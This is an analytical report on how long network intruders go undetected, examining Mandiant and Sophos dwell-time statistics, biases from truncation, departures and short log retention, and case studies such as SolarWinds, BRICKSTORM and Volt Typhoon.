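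| 2023 | 23% | 5 | 10 to 30 | 10 |
| 2024 | 21% | 6 or 7 | 11 to 30 | 11 |
| 2025 | 13% | 9 | 14 to 30 | 14 |

The ranges are deductions. The lower limits hold because removing ransomware cases can't lower the overall median if the ransomware median is below it. The upper limits assume that every ransomware case was discovered within 30 days, which leaves as few quick cases as possible among the rest. The 2024 ransomware figure comes from two regional medians.

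Ransomware's share of cases rose from 14% to 25% in 2020, which Mandiant called a "major factor" in that year's fall in the median, according to SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*. That year 78% of ransomware cases were detected within 30 days, which implies about 44% for all other cases. If ransomware had stayed at 14% of cases and nothing else about 2020 had been different, the median would have been about 33 days instead of 24. By this rough calculation, the growth of ransomware accounts for about nine of the 32 days by which the median fell.

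The regional figures for 2020 also suggest that the mix of attacks mattered. In the Americas, where more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. It rose from 54 days to 76 in Asia-Pacific, where ransomware became less common, and from 54 days to 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If defenders everywhere had become faster, the median should have fallen in those regions too. In 2023 the Asia-Pacific median dropped from 33 days to 9, and Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) suggests that the region's unusually high share of ransomware was the reason.

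The 2022 figures seem to contradict the explanation that the median fell because ransomware made up a growing share of cases. CRN's *5 Key Takeaways From Mandiant's 2023 Threat Report* (2023) reports that ransomware fell from 23% of cases to 18% and that the median dwell time for ransomware rose from five days to nine. Both changes should have raised the overall median, but it fell from 21 days to 16.

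Another change in the mix of cases may explain the apparent improvement in 2022. The 2021 cases included many victims of SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that spread through a software supplier's updates. According to SecurityWeek, supply-chain compromises started 17% of that year's intrusions, and 86% of those were related to SolarWinds. SolarWinds therefore accounted for about 15% of the cases in which investigators knew how the intruder got in, and perhaps 10% to 15% of all cases. If all of these lasted more than three weeks, the 2021 median without them would have been about 11 to 15 days. In that case, the apparent improvement could have come entirely from SolarWinds victims dropping out of the data.

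In 2023, ransomware's share of cases rose back to 23% and its median dwell time fell back to five days. Mandiant's report said the larger share was likely driving the shorter dwell times. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) quotes that explanation and adds that detection had improved because "the attacker helped a bit more."

A comparison of 2020 with 2023 avoids most of these problems. Ransomware made up 25% of cases in 2020 and 23% in 2023, with a median dwell time of five days in both years. Attackers tried to make money in a similar share of investigations, 38% and 36%. SolarWinds doesn't affect the comparison much either, since supply-chain compromises started less than 1% of the 2020 intrusions. Because ransomware's share and speed barely changed, they can't explain why the overall median fell from 24 days to 10. The median for cases without ransomware also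 fell, from 45 days to somewhere between 10 and 30.

Mandiant found that attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 14% of its 2025 cases. They did so in 44% of ransomware cases, which amounts to about 6% of all cases. Most of the other notifications presumably came from criminals who had stolen data and threatened to publish it.

The 2025 median would still be under 30 days without the intrusions that attackers announced. About 62% of all cases came to light within 30 days. Attackers announced 14% of all cases, and even if all of those were among the 62%, the other 48% would be more than half of the remaining 86%. The median for all cases was 78 days in 2018 and 56 in 2019, so there is still a large fall to explain.

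These comparisons don't cover the fall from 416 days in 2011 to 78 in 2018. Mandiant's clients seem to have changed a great deal in 2012, so a shift in the mix could explain more of the fall in those years than it has since.

### Faster attackers

Ransomware cases are the best place to check whether attackers got faster, because these attacks have a clear end. At Mandiant's clients, the median dwell time in ransomware cases was five days in 2020 and nine in 2025, so faster ransomware doesn't explain why the overall median is lower now than in 2020. The ransomware median did drop from nine days to five in 2023, and Nick Richard of Mandiant told TechTarget that attackers may have been hurrying because they ran a greater risk of exposure. If so, they have since slowed down again.

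Attacks sped up more clearly among Sophos's clients. The company's *Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (2023) gives a median dwell time of five days for ransomware attacks, down 44% in a year and 72% since its records began, which implies earlier medians of about nine and 18 days. Sophos, like Richard, thinks attackers sped up partly because they knew defenders were detecting more.

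Faster attackers and faster defenders both lower the median dwell time, which makes them hard to tell apart. If an attacker plans to announce the intrusion, the dwell time ends as soon as someone notices it or the attacker makes contact. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance per day of noticing an intruder. If attackers take 20 days to finish and then make contact, defenders catch 63% of them before they finish, and the median dwell time is 14 days. If attackers finish in five days, defenders catch only 22%, and the median is five days. The median falls by nearly two-thirds, even though defenders are no better at noticing intruders and more attacks succeed.

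Sophos also measures how long intruders take to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions across many company networks. In its latest data this took a median of 3.4 hours, 70% less than the year before, when SecurityBrief UK reported a median of 11 hours. But the time from that attempt to detection rose by 16%, so the whole intrusion was not much shorter.

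Faster hand-offs between criminal groups have also shortened intrusions, but only slightly. Mandiant found that the median time before a second group gained access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Cutting eight hours from a nine-day intrusion shortens it by less than 4%.

The division of labour between criminals can lengthen an intrusion. Sophos' *Active Adversary Recap 2022* (2022) reports that the median dwell time in Sophos' cases rose from 11 days in 2020 to 15 in 2021. It attributes the rise to access brokers, who break into networks and quietly keep a way in while they look for a buyer, which adds to the dwell time.

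Faster attacks also can't explain shorter dwell times when the intruder wants to stay. A spy who copies files in an hour instead of a week still has no reason to reveal the intrusion. Speed shortens dwell times mainly in extortion and in thefts that victims soon notice.

### Faster detection

The best evidence for faster detection comes from intrusions that victims found themselves, because no attacker revealed those with a ransom note. The median dwell time for these intrusions fell from 80 days in 2016 to nine in 2025, while the share of intrusions that victims found was about half in both years. The kinds of intruder they found may have changed too, and some ransomware victims may have counted as finding an intrusion when staff noticed that their files no longer opened.

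Steven Stone of Mandiant similarly suggested in Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* that victims may detect ransomware quickly only because the attackers have set it off. But his figures also show that median dwell time for intrusions without ransomware fell from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021, even though the 2021 data included many SolarWinds victims.

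Ransomware victims have started to find more of the intrusions themselves. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024*, they found 30% of ransomware cases in 2023, while attackers announced about 53%. In 2025 victims found 41% and attackers announced 44%. This comparison is useful because it covers a single type of crime, but it isn't conclusive. The median ransomware case also lengthened from five days to nine, which gave staff more time to notice, and the 2025 figures rest on only about 54 cases.

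People in the industry cite several causes. In IT Brew's *A low ‘dwell time’ reflects a high-speed security landscape*, Stone says both defenders and attackers are faster than ever. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, credits better tools, better processes and more attention from company boards. Stuart McKenzie, who ran Mandiant's consulting arm in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Intrusion Detection Time at an All-Time Low* (2023) that defenders had improved but attackers had also become more brazen. Mandiant and its competitors sell detection services, so they benefit when people believe that better detection works.

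EDR, the monitoring software on computers and servers, is the tool that most plausibly made a difference. The ideal test would compare similar victims with and without it, but Sophos's data are only suggestive. About 40% of the organisations in its 2024 cases had unprotected machines, and 29% of its cases a year later involved such machines. Between those years, Sophos also added cases from a competitor it had bought, which changed the make-up of its data.

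Comparing monitored with unmonitored clients is a more direct test, because MDR services add people who watch the alerts. In 2024, the median was one day for MDR clients and seven for clients who called in Sophos only once they suspected an intrusion. Monitoring seems to have shortened ransomware cases by about one day, from four days to three. Brenner's *MDR vs IR* reports a drop from seven days to three, but Sophos (2025) gives seven days as the median for all its incident-response cases and four for those with ransomware.

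The gap was far wider for intrusions that didn't involve ransomware. Their median was 11.5 days among the incident-response clients. Among the monitored clients it must have been about a day or less, since the overall median there was one day and ransomware cases took longer. Ransomware made up 65% of the incident-response cases but only 29% of the monitored ones. The larger share of ransomware should have shortened the incident-response dwell times, so it can't explain why they were longer.

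Even so, monitoring may not account for the whole gap. An intrusion that a monitoring team stops on the first day is recorded as a network breach, though it might have become a ransomware case by the fifth. Companies that pay for monitoring are probably more careful in other ways too. Unmonitored companies are more likely to call for help once an intrusion has become serious, so the data leave out intrusions that their own staff stopped quickly.

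Sophos's overall median dwell time fell from four days to two in 2024 because Sophos had begun to include managed detection and response (MDR) cases, according to SecurityBrief UK. This change in the mix of clients lowered the median, just as a change in the mix of crimes can.

Mandiant's longest cases have not shortened as much as its median. The median fell from 78 days in 2018 to 14 in 2025, a factor of 5.6. If every intrusion had shortened by that factor, the share lasting more than a year in 2025 would equal the share lasting more than 5.6 years in 2018. At most 1% of the 2018 cases lasted that long, but 6% of the 2025 cases lasted more than a year. Either quick cases became more common, or defenders became much better at catching ordinary intruders and only a little better at catching well-hidden ones.

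### The rise in 2025

The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and the mix of attackers changed in a way that would raise it. Financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of the groups Mandiant observed, while espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. Ransomware fell from 21% of cases to 13%.

The firm has given two reasons for the rise. Its full report attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, which would mean the mix of cases had changed. The Mandiant announcement of the report instead says the rise likely reflects growing sophistication in evading defences, which would mean some intruders had become harder to find.

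The increase in espionage's share is large enough to explain the rise in the median without any improvement in evasion. Suppose espionage made up the same share of cases as of groups, its median was 122 days in both years, and nothing else changed. Doubling its share from 8% to 16% would then have raised the overall median from 11 days to about 15 to 17, slightly above the actual figure of 14. This estimate is rough because one group can be responsible for many cases, and Mandiant couldn't determine the motive of 35% of the groups in 2024.

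The longest cases fit this explanation less well. With twice as much espionage, the share of intrusions lasting more than six months should have risen from 13.4% to about 15%, but it fell to 11.6%. The shortfall is about 15 cases, which could be chance. If it isn't, either espionage cases were shorter in 2025 than in 2024 or defenders found other long-running intruders sooner.

The medians by source of notice don't indicate a general decline in detection either. Victims who found the intrusion themselves took a median of nine days, compared with ten the year before, and they found a larger share of the cases. The rise is most plausibly due to a change in the mix of cases, though a three-day change in a few hundred cases may be chance.

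### What would separate the causes

The most useful figure that seems to be missing is a yearly median dwell time for espionage alone. Spies rarely announce themselves and have little reason to leave early, so a fall in their dwell time would be good evidence of better detection. Mandiant's median for 2025 is 122 days, which would lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the median a decade earlier was 400 days or 100. Even a full series would need careful interpretation, since a single large campaign such as SolarWinds can change which spies are in the data.

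We could tell whether dwell time in extortion cases fell because attackers got quicker or because detection improved if we knew how long attackers take when nobody interrupts them and how many of them defenders catch before they finish. It would also help to know which victims had EDR or outside monitoring when the intruder arrived, and to follow the same kinds of client from year to year.

The medians for cases without ransomware can partly substitute for an espionage series. Mandiant's fell from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021, and Sophos's, for its incident-response cases, fell from 11.5 days in 2024 to six in 2025. But these cases range from spying to hijacked email accounts, so the median can fall because the mix of cases changes. Sophos's probably fell partly because its new hourly service brought in many small email cases.

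The intrusions in Mandiant's data that lasted more than six months are probably closer to what data on espionage alone would look like, since few ransomware attackers wait that long. These long intrusions fell from 32% of cases in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025. But 59% of them lasted more than a year in 2018 and 52% in 2025, a difference that could easily be chance because there were only about 48 long intrusions in 2025.

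These percentages imply that the detection rate between the sixth and twelfth months rose from about 0.29% to 0.36% per day. The rate implied by the overall median rose from 0.9% to 5% per day. In 2025, an intruder who had already stayed hidden for six months therefore had almost as good a chance of lasting another six as one in 2018.

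## What the figures miss: intrusions never found or wrongly dated

Published dwell times cover only detected intrusions, so they leave out intruders who are still hidden and those who left unnoticed. Even for detected intrusions, investigators can date the break-in too late because the records of it no longer exist. These gaps mostly make dwell times look too short. They matter little for ransomware, where the attacker soon makes contact, but a great deal for intruders who want to stay hidden.

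### Intrusions that are still hidden

If a kind of intruder stays hidden for three years on average, with the same chance of detection every day, and never leaves voluntarily, the true median dwell time is about 760 days. An investigator who studies the intrusions that began in the last two years can count only those already found. If the break-ins happened at an even pace, 27% of them have been found, and the median dwell time of those found is about 183 days, less than a quarter of the true figure.

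The sample is biased toward short dwell times because it includes an intrusion that began last month only if someone found it within a month. Even the oldest intrusions in the sample give too low a figure, since none can have a dwell time above two years. Defenders have found 49% of the intrusions that began exactly two years ago, and the median dwell time of those found is 305 days.

Statisticians call this right truncation, and they have studied it mostly in epidemics. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 20 March would be in that group if they died within about 16 days, but someone who fell ill on 31 March would be in it only if they died within five. The group's average time from symptoms to death is therefore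 shorter than the true average.

This problem affects Mandiant's yearly figures less than the invented sample, because the firm counts each intrusion in the year it identified it, however long ago the intrusion began. If the same number of intrusions begins every year, the bias disappears, because slow intrusions from earlier years make up for this year's slow ones that haven't been found yet.

The bias returns when intrusions are becoming more common, because recent break-ins then outnumber old ones. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* makes the same point about the early stages of an outbreak. If new intrusions grow at a daily rate *g*, those that began *t* days ago are scarcer among today's detections by a factor of e^(−*gt*) than they would be if the number of new intrusions per day were steady. When the detection rate is constant, the growth rate adds to it, and the observed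 median dwell time is 0.693 divided by their sum.

| True median (days) | Observed if new intrusions grow 20% a year | Observed if they double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| 122 | 112 | 91 |
| 760 | 491 | 247 |

Growth in the number of intrusions barely affects a median of two weeks, so this kind of truncation can't explain much of the recent fall in the overall median. It matters more for espionage. If espionage intrusions had been doubling every year, the median of 122 days that Mandiant observed in 2025 would correspond to a true median of about six months.

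A sudden improvement in detection causes the opposite error. The earlier mixture of easy and hard intrusions had an overall median of about 22 days. If every defender ran a perfect search on the same day, about 95% of the intrusions they found would be hard ones, because easy ones rarely last long enough to accumulate. The median dwell time of the intrusions found that day would be about 129 days. As *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (2022) explains for medical studies, a sample of people who already have a condition contains too many long cases. A new scanning tool can therefore raise the median dwell time in the year it comes out, even though defenders have become better at finding intruders.

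### Intruders who leave first

Many intruders leave before anyone discovers them, which can make recorded dwell times misleadingly short. Suppose defenders have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of noticing a particular kind of intruder, the intruder has a 1 in 100 chance per day of leaving for good, and nobody ever discovers an intruder who has left. Each day 1.1% of the hidden intrusions end, and only one in eleven of those endings is a detection, so defenders detect 9% of the intrusions. The dwell times they record average 91 days, although they would need 1,000 days on average to find an intruder who stayed.

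The average is so short because intruders can be detected only before they leave, and after a year about 98% of these intruders have either left or been detected. The recorded dwell times depend on the sum of the rates at which intruders leave and are detected, so many different pairs of rates would produce the same dwell times.

| Chance of detection per day | Chance of leaving per day | Average recorded dwell time | Share ever detected | Hidden at any moment, if defenders detect 100 a year |
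|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 91 days | 9% | 274 |
| 0.55% | 0.55% | 91 days | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91 days | 91% | 27 |
| 1.1% | 0 | 91 days | 100% | 25 |

All four rows also have the same median and the same shares of cases over six months and over a year. Someone with only the dwell times of detected intrusions, even thousands of them, could not tell whether defenders were catching nearly every intruder or one in eleven.

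The average recorded dwell time can also fall because intruders leave sooner, even if defenders get no better at detecting them. If the intruders in the top row learned to finish sooner and their chance of leaving doubled to 2% per day, the average would drop from 91 days to 48, and the share of intrusions caught would fall from 9% to about 5%.

Some intruders enter quietly, copy data and leave without making contact. Sophos's investigators often found this in cases of data theft without ransomware or a known extortion demand, which made up nearly 13% of its latest cases, the highest share since its reports began in 2021. They could not attribute 84% of these data-theft cases to any known group. The figures include only thefts that were discovered. There were very probably others, but nobody knows how many.

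An intrusion can be discovered after the intruder has left. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes several victims where the intruder had already removed the BRICKSTORM back door from their systems, but investigators found it in old backups. The dwell time in such cases depends on the definition. For an intruder who stayed for 30 days and was discovered 300 days after the break-in, it could be 30 days if only the days of presence count, as in Mandiant's wording, or 300 if it runs until discovery.

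The assumption of a fixed chance of leaving is also too simple. A thief may leave as soon as they have copied the data, while a spy may have no reason to leave. Ransomware attackers seldom leave without the victim knowing, unless their attack fails. The error from departures is therefore likely to be largest for quiet theft and small for extortion.

### Logs that start too late

When Mandiant describes its longest cases, it counts from the "first evidence of malicious activity", which may be later than the first access.

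The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, and in many of them the victim's logs no longer covered the break-in. Yoder and colleagues report that they consistently struggled to determine how the intruder got in. In at least one case, they showed that the intruder had exploited a previously unknown flaw. In others, they found early activity on devices at the edge of the network, but no definite proof of how it began. The intruder had also used scripts designed to hide the entry point. If investigators dated some of these intrusions from the first surviving trace, the true average is longer than 393 days.

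The error could be large when many intrusions last longer than the logs cover. Suppose that intrusions are detected at a constant rate, that their true median dwell time is 122 days, and that investigators have only 90 days of logs to date them. About 60% of the intrusions would have started before the logs did, and all of those would appear to be 90 days old. The recorded median would be 90 days, and the mean would drop from 176 days to about 70. If the true median were 14 days, 90 days of logs would cause almost no error, because only about 1% of intrusions would last longer than 90 days.

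Many logs cover far less than 90 days. In the Sophos data, cases with logs missing because of short retention doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that keep records for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. Logs missing for any reason were the second most common weakness Sophos recorded, after a lack of multi-factor authentication, at 59% of cases. If seven days of firewall records were the only evidence, a true median of 14 days would be measured as seven.

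The real error must be smaller than these figures suggest, because investigators also use file dates, backups and records on other machines. Without these sources, Mandiant could not have dated 6% of its 2025 cases to more than a year before detection. A cluster of cases at exactly 90 days would suggest that short logs were distorting the data, but Mandiant's published breakdown would hide it by grouping together everything from 31 days to six months.

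Missing logs can also remove a case from the data. Sophos excluded incidents that it could not clarify sufficiently, even after asking the lead investigators. The longer an intrusion lasts, the more likely its early logs are gone, so these exclusions probably remove more long cases than short ones.

Stolen passwords can also make the recorded dwell time too short. In 42% of the Sophos cases, the underlying cause was a compromised password or other login credential, and investigators could not tell how the attacker had got it. The theft could have happened long before the login from which they measured dwell time. If malware on an office computer stole the password months earlier, an intruder had already been in the network and the recorded time is too short. The recorded time is correct if the attacker bought the password from someone who had tricked an employee at home, because nobody had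 yet entered the company's network.

Investigators can also date a break-in too early if they mistake an earlier intruder's traces for those of the one they are investigating. This could easily happen on a machine like the mail server where Mandiant found three separate groups.

### Searching old records

Researchers can find attacks that defenders missed by searching records stored before anyone knew what to look for. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) did this for zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that are not yet public. It used data from the antivirus company Symantec on 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share it. The most useful part was a history of the programs, harmless or not, that those computers had downloaded since February 2008, with 32 billion reports on about 300 million files.

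They began with flaws that had since become public and looked up the malicious programs that Symantec associated with each one. They got the programs' digital fingerprints from antivirus records, then searched the download history for the earliest appearance of each fingerprint. If a program had appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, someone had been using the flaw in secret.

The search found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The time from first recorded use to public disclosure ranged from 19 days to 30 months and averaged 312 days. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws turned up in attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so a much smaller collection of records would probably have missed most of them.

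The 312 days measure how long a method of attack stayed out of public view worldwide, not the dwell time on any one computer, which may have been an hour or a year. The count ends at public disclosure, although the software's maker may have known of the flaw earlier. But the result shows that attacks can go on for months on real computers with antivirus software installed, without the industry recognising them.

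Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds, because their download history had a fixed beginning. A flaw disclosed in December 2008 could have a recorded duration of ten months at most, even if attackers had used it for five years. All but one of the later flaws had stayed unknown for more than 16 months, which suggests that the short history reduced the recorded durations of some earlier ones. The study also omits any flaws that attackers were still keeping secret, because it could include only those that had become public by the time of the search.

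Comparing the automated search's finds with a second list gives a rough estimate of how many zero-day flaws both missed. Symantec's analysts had reported 43 over the same four years, and the search found about seven of them, or 16%. If it also found 16% of all zero-day flaws in use, its 18 finds imply a total of about 110. The two lists together contain about 54, so roughly half would be on neither list. This estimate assumes that the search was equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the analysts had found it, which is doubtful because the search worked poorly for web-based and targeted attacks. The estimate also excludes flaws that never became public.

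In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020) worked with the security company Barracuda Networks to estimate how long attackers had been active in 989 hijacked business accounts, using stored Microsoft Office 365 logs. Barracuda's software had flagged each account, and the employer's own staff had confirmed the hijacking.

The researchers built a profile of each user's normal logins between two months and one month before the first alert. For the month before that alert and the month after it, they attributed a login to the attacker if it came from a country new to that user, or from both a new state or province and a new type of device. Most of the accounts were at a few employers, so the researchers drew a smaller sample of 159 accounts at 111 organisations.

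In 51% of those accounts the attacker was active for at least a day, and in 37% for at least a week. Shah and colleagues regard these periods as reasonable lower bounds. They run from the attacker's first login to the last, including logins in the month after the alert, so they only approximate dwell times. In seven of 11 accounts that sent malicious emails, the first such email came about three days after the attacker's first login. A search for unusual logins could have caught those attackers before they did anything a colleague might notice.

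The method looked back only a month before the alert and treated everything earlier as the real user's behaviour, so it could not have found an attacker who had been in an account for much longer. If an attacker had arrived six weeks before the alert, their early logins would have become part of the normal profile, and the method would then have labelled their later logins harmless. The method could also overstate how long an intrusion lasted. Its rules had a false positive rate of 11% in a test on 20 accounts, and one business trip mistaken for an attack could make an hour-long intrusion appear to have lasted several weeks.

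The same study gives a rare measurement of how often a search misses intruders who are known to be there. Of 713 hijacked accounts with enough history to analyse, 60 had no logins that the rules identified as an attacker's. The researchers examined ten of the 60 by hand. In six, the attacker had, perhaps on purpose, logged in only from states where the real user also did.

Companies can make similar searches of their own logs when they learn of a new threat. In *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) studied a company with more than 300,000 employees. Its records contained matches for 5,789 indicators of compromise, which are addresses, file fingerprints and other signs of known attacks. For 530 of these indicators, or 9%, the first match dated from about a day before the indicator existed. A match may be only a suspicious email, so these were not 530 intrusions.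 The company could find the earlier matches only because it had kept the logs. Anthropic's search of stored transcripts from its AI models is the same kind of retrospective search.

### What statistics can and can't correct

Survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, can correct for some of the missing intrusions if investigators know when each detected one began. In this invented example, an investigator has three groups of intrusions and knows how long each took to find.

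| Intrusions began | Found in the first year | Found in the second year | Found in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Two years ago | 40 | 30 | – |
| One year ago | 40 | – | – |

Of the 210 intrusions found so far, 120, or 57%, were found within a year. That share is too high because the newer groups have not yet had time for slow discoveries. Seaman and colleagues describe a correction that works backwards from the longest times. Only the oldest group could include third-year discoveries, which made up 30 of its 100 cases, so 70% were found sooner. The two older groups together had 140 discoveries within two years, of which 80, or 57%, were in the first year. The corrected share found within a year is therefore 57% of 70%, or 40%. The oldest group alone would suggest the same figure, but this method also uses data from the newer groups.

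The 40% is a share of the intrusions found within three years, not of all intrusions. The table would be the same if another 900 intrusions from each group were still hidden. It is therefore consistent with defenders finding anywhere from almost none to all of the intrusions within that period.

The same limit applies to the intruders who stay hidden for three years on average. With two years of data, the correction would raise the median from 183 days to 305, which is the correct median for intrusions found within two years. The true median is 760 days, and an analyst can estimate it only by assuming that the chance of detection stays the same after the second year. *Improved Non-parametric Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Arbitrarily Censored Survival Data* (2021) calls any estimate beyond the last observation "pure extrapolation".

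A model that fits the observed cases perfectly can still be wrong about the rest. Seaman and colleagues warn that a population may contain a second group with much longer times, such as COVID-19 patients kept alive on ventilators for long periods. The warning applies well to intrusions, where a constant detection rate doesn't fit even the cases that investigators have found. The basic correction also assumes that dwell times don't depend on when the intrusion began, which is wrong if defenders have become faster over the years.

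Corrections for truncation work best when the process is short compared with the period of observation. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the mean incubation period of COVID-19 from 65 early cases in Wuhan as 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after. Data from Wuhan that ran almost three weeks longer gave 4.84 days, close to the corrected figure. A similar check on intrusions that last for years would take years.

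A yearly caseload leaves out intrusions found before January or after December, so it is truncated at both ends. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* analyses medical data with the same limitation, from 295 people who caught HIV from blood transfusions and were diagnosed with AIDS between 1982 and 1986. The method gives more weight to the cases that were less likely to enter the sample. For the longest incubation times, the estimated chance of entering was close to zero, so the analysis had to limit the weights of a few patients, which would otherwise have been enormous. A few very long intrusions would cause the same problem if the method were applied to dwell times.

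*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* recommends publishing estimates both with and without correction for truncation. Security firms could make that possible by releasing the start date and dwell time of each case, without naming any victims.

No such correction can account for intruders who leave for good unnoticed, because they never enter the data. Telling apart the rows of the table of detection and departure rates requires information from outside the detected cases, which a thorough search of randomly chosen networks could supply. If a group of organisations detects 100 intrusions a year, and the search implies that 274 of the organisations have a hidden intruder at any moment, the detection rate is about 0.1% per day. If the search implies only 25, the rate is about 1.1%. But the search has to be able to find intruders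 whom ordinary monitoring misses, and the estimate would still omit any who could evade both.

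## Intrusions that stayed hidden for years

Intruders have gone unnoticed for about five years in the Bulgarian government's networks and for nearly ten in an isolated network at a large organisation. These cases prove that intruders can stay hidden for years, but not that they commonly do. In the seven cases below, none of the intruders needed to make money from the break-in, and most worked from equipment that defenders weren't watching.

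| Case | First access | Discovery | Time hidden | Victims | Aim | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | From March 2020 | December 2020 | Up to 9 months | About 110 entered, of 18,000 that received the altered software | Espionage | A login check at one victim, which warned the rest |
| BRICKSTORM | About 13 months before discovery | From March 2025 | 393 days on average | An unknown number of US organisations | Espionage | Searches of backups, in some cases |
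| UNC3524 | By November 2020 in the longest cases | By May 2022 | At least 18 months in some cases | At least 10 organisations | Espionage through email | Unclear |
| Russian healthcare | Early 2024 | December 2025 | Nearly 2 years | One organisation | Probably espionage | Unclear |
| Bulgarian government | 2021 | August 2026 | About 5 years | Many state institutions | Government documents | A new monitoring system |
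| Volt Typhoon | By February 2019 in the longest cases | By February 2024 | At least 5 years in some networks | Several infrastructure organisations | Readiness to disrupt infrastructure | US agencies' work on breaches |
| Velvet Ant | 2016 or earlier | By June 2026 | Nearly 10 years | One organisation | Espionage | Unclear |

SolarWinds, BRICKSTORM, UNC3524 and Volt Typhoon are campaigns, meaning sets of intrusions at several victims by the same intruder with shared tools. The SolarWinds campaign was the largest and shortest of the four. In March 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds began receiving an altered version of its network-management program, and the security company FireEye discovered the alteration that December. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since at least September 2019, about 15 months before the discovery. About 18,000 customers received the altered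 program. In February 2021 the White House counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders then entered, or 0.6% of the recipients.

### What the durations measure

The 393-day dwell time for BRICKSTORM is a mean. Mandiant suspects that a group linked to China used this back door against American law firms, technology companies and outsourcing firms. Yoder and colleagues don't give the number of victims or the spread of their dwell times, so a few very long intrusions could account for much of the average. For example, if eight victims had dwell times of 150 days and two had dwell times of 1,365, the mean would be 393 days. The median would be 150 days, not far above the median of 122 days for Mandiant's espionage cases in 2025.

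The figures for Volt Typhoon and UNC3524 describe only the longest cases. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, reports that US agencies saw signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. UNC3524 is Mandiant's label for a group that spied on corporate email. Bienstock, Derr and colleagues (2022) found in *UNC3524* that the group had gone undetected for at least 18 months in some cases. Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of victims at ten or more. The other victims may have noticed much sooner.

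An early trace and a late one don't prove that an intruder was present the whole time in between. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sygnia found evidence of activity as early as 2016 by Velvet Ant, a group linked to China. The group could have lost its access for a year and regained it. Something similar may have happened to UNC3524, which changed how it logged in to victims' mail systems over time. Bienstock and colleagues suggest that routine changes to the companies' systems may have locked it out occasionally. Gaps don't affect dwell time, but they matter to anyone who wants to know how long a program can keep running on one machine.

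The Bulgarian figure is also approximate, because the government dates the first access only to 2021. The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026) reports that a monitoring system detected suspicious activity in August 2026, so the dwell time was between 4 years 7 months and 5 years 8 months. The minister responsible, Ivan Vassilev, believes several international hacking groups were behind the operation but has no conclusive evidence tying them to a particular government. If the groups came one after another, no single intruder may have stayed for five years.

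The Russian case rests on the account of one security firm, Solar, which discovered the intrusion in December 2025 and traced the earliest signs to early 2024, 20 to 23 months earlier. Solar blamed the Cyber Partisans, a Belarusian activist group known for attacks on government agencies and businesses in Belarus and Russia. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Belarusian hacktivists spent two years inside Russian healthcare network, researchers say* that Solar belongs to the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom and did not name the victim. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the dates or the attribution, though Solar has no obvious reason to exaggerate how long a Russian organisation failed to notice the intrusion.

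### Equipment that nobody watched

The intruders in the BRICKSTORM and UNC3524 cases put their back doors on appliances, which are single-purpose machines such as storage systems, firewalls and the devices that spread traffic across servers. Appliances generally can't run EDR. Yoder and colleagues add that organisations often have no complete list of their appliances, that security teams don't monitor them, and that their records don't reach the central logs. An intruder can stay on such a machine without doing anything an ordinary security team would see.

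In the Bulgarian case, the problem was that the state's defences did not work as a single system, according to the country's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation in *Държавата прекъсна най-продължителната известна кибершпионска операция срещу българската администрация*. The attackers had access to the infrastructure that state institutions use to exchange information, and they moved between parts of it. Someone who monitors one ministry can easily miss an intruder whose activity looks odd only when compared with activity at several others.

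Velvet Ant's victim had relied on isolation to protect part of its network, which had no direct connection to the internet. The group reached it in stages, from internet-facing servers through the organisation's ordinary office network. Isolation makes a network harder to enter, but it may also make its owners less watchful once someone is inside. In the Russian case, the intruders hid their program among the files of legitimate software already on the system, in a location that defenders trusted and did not monitor, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Hid Vasilek Backdoor in VMware Tools During 2-Year Russian Healthcare Intrusion* (2026).

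SolarWinds is an exception. The altered program ran on ordinary servers, many of which had security software. Customers trusted it because it came from their supplier as a normal update.

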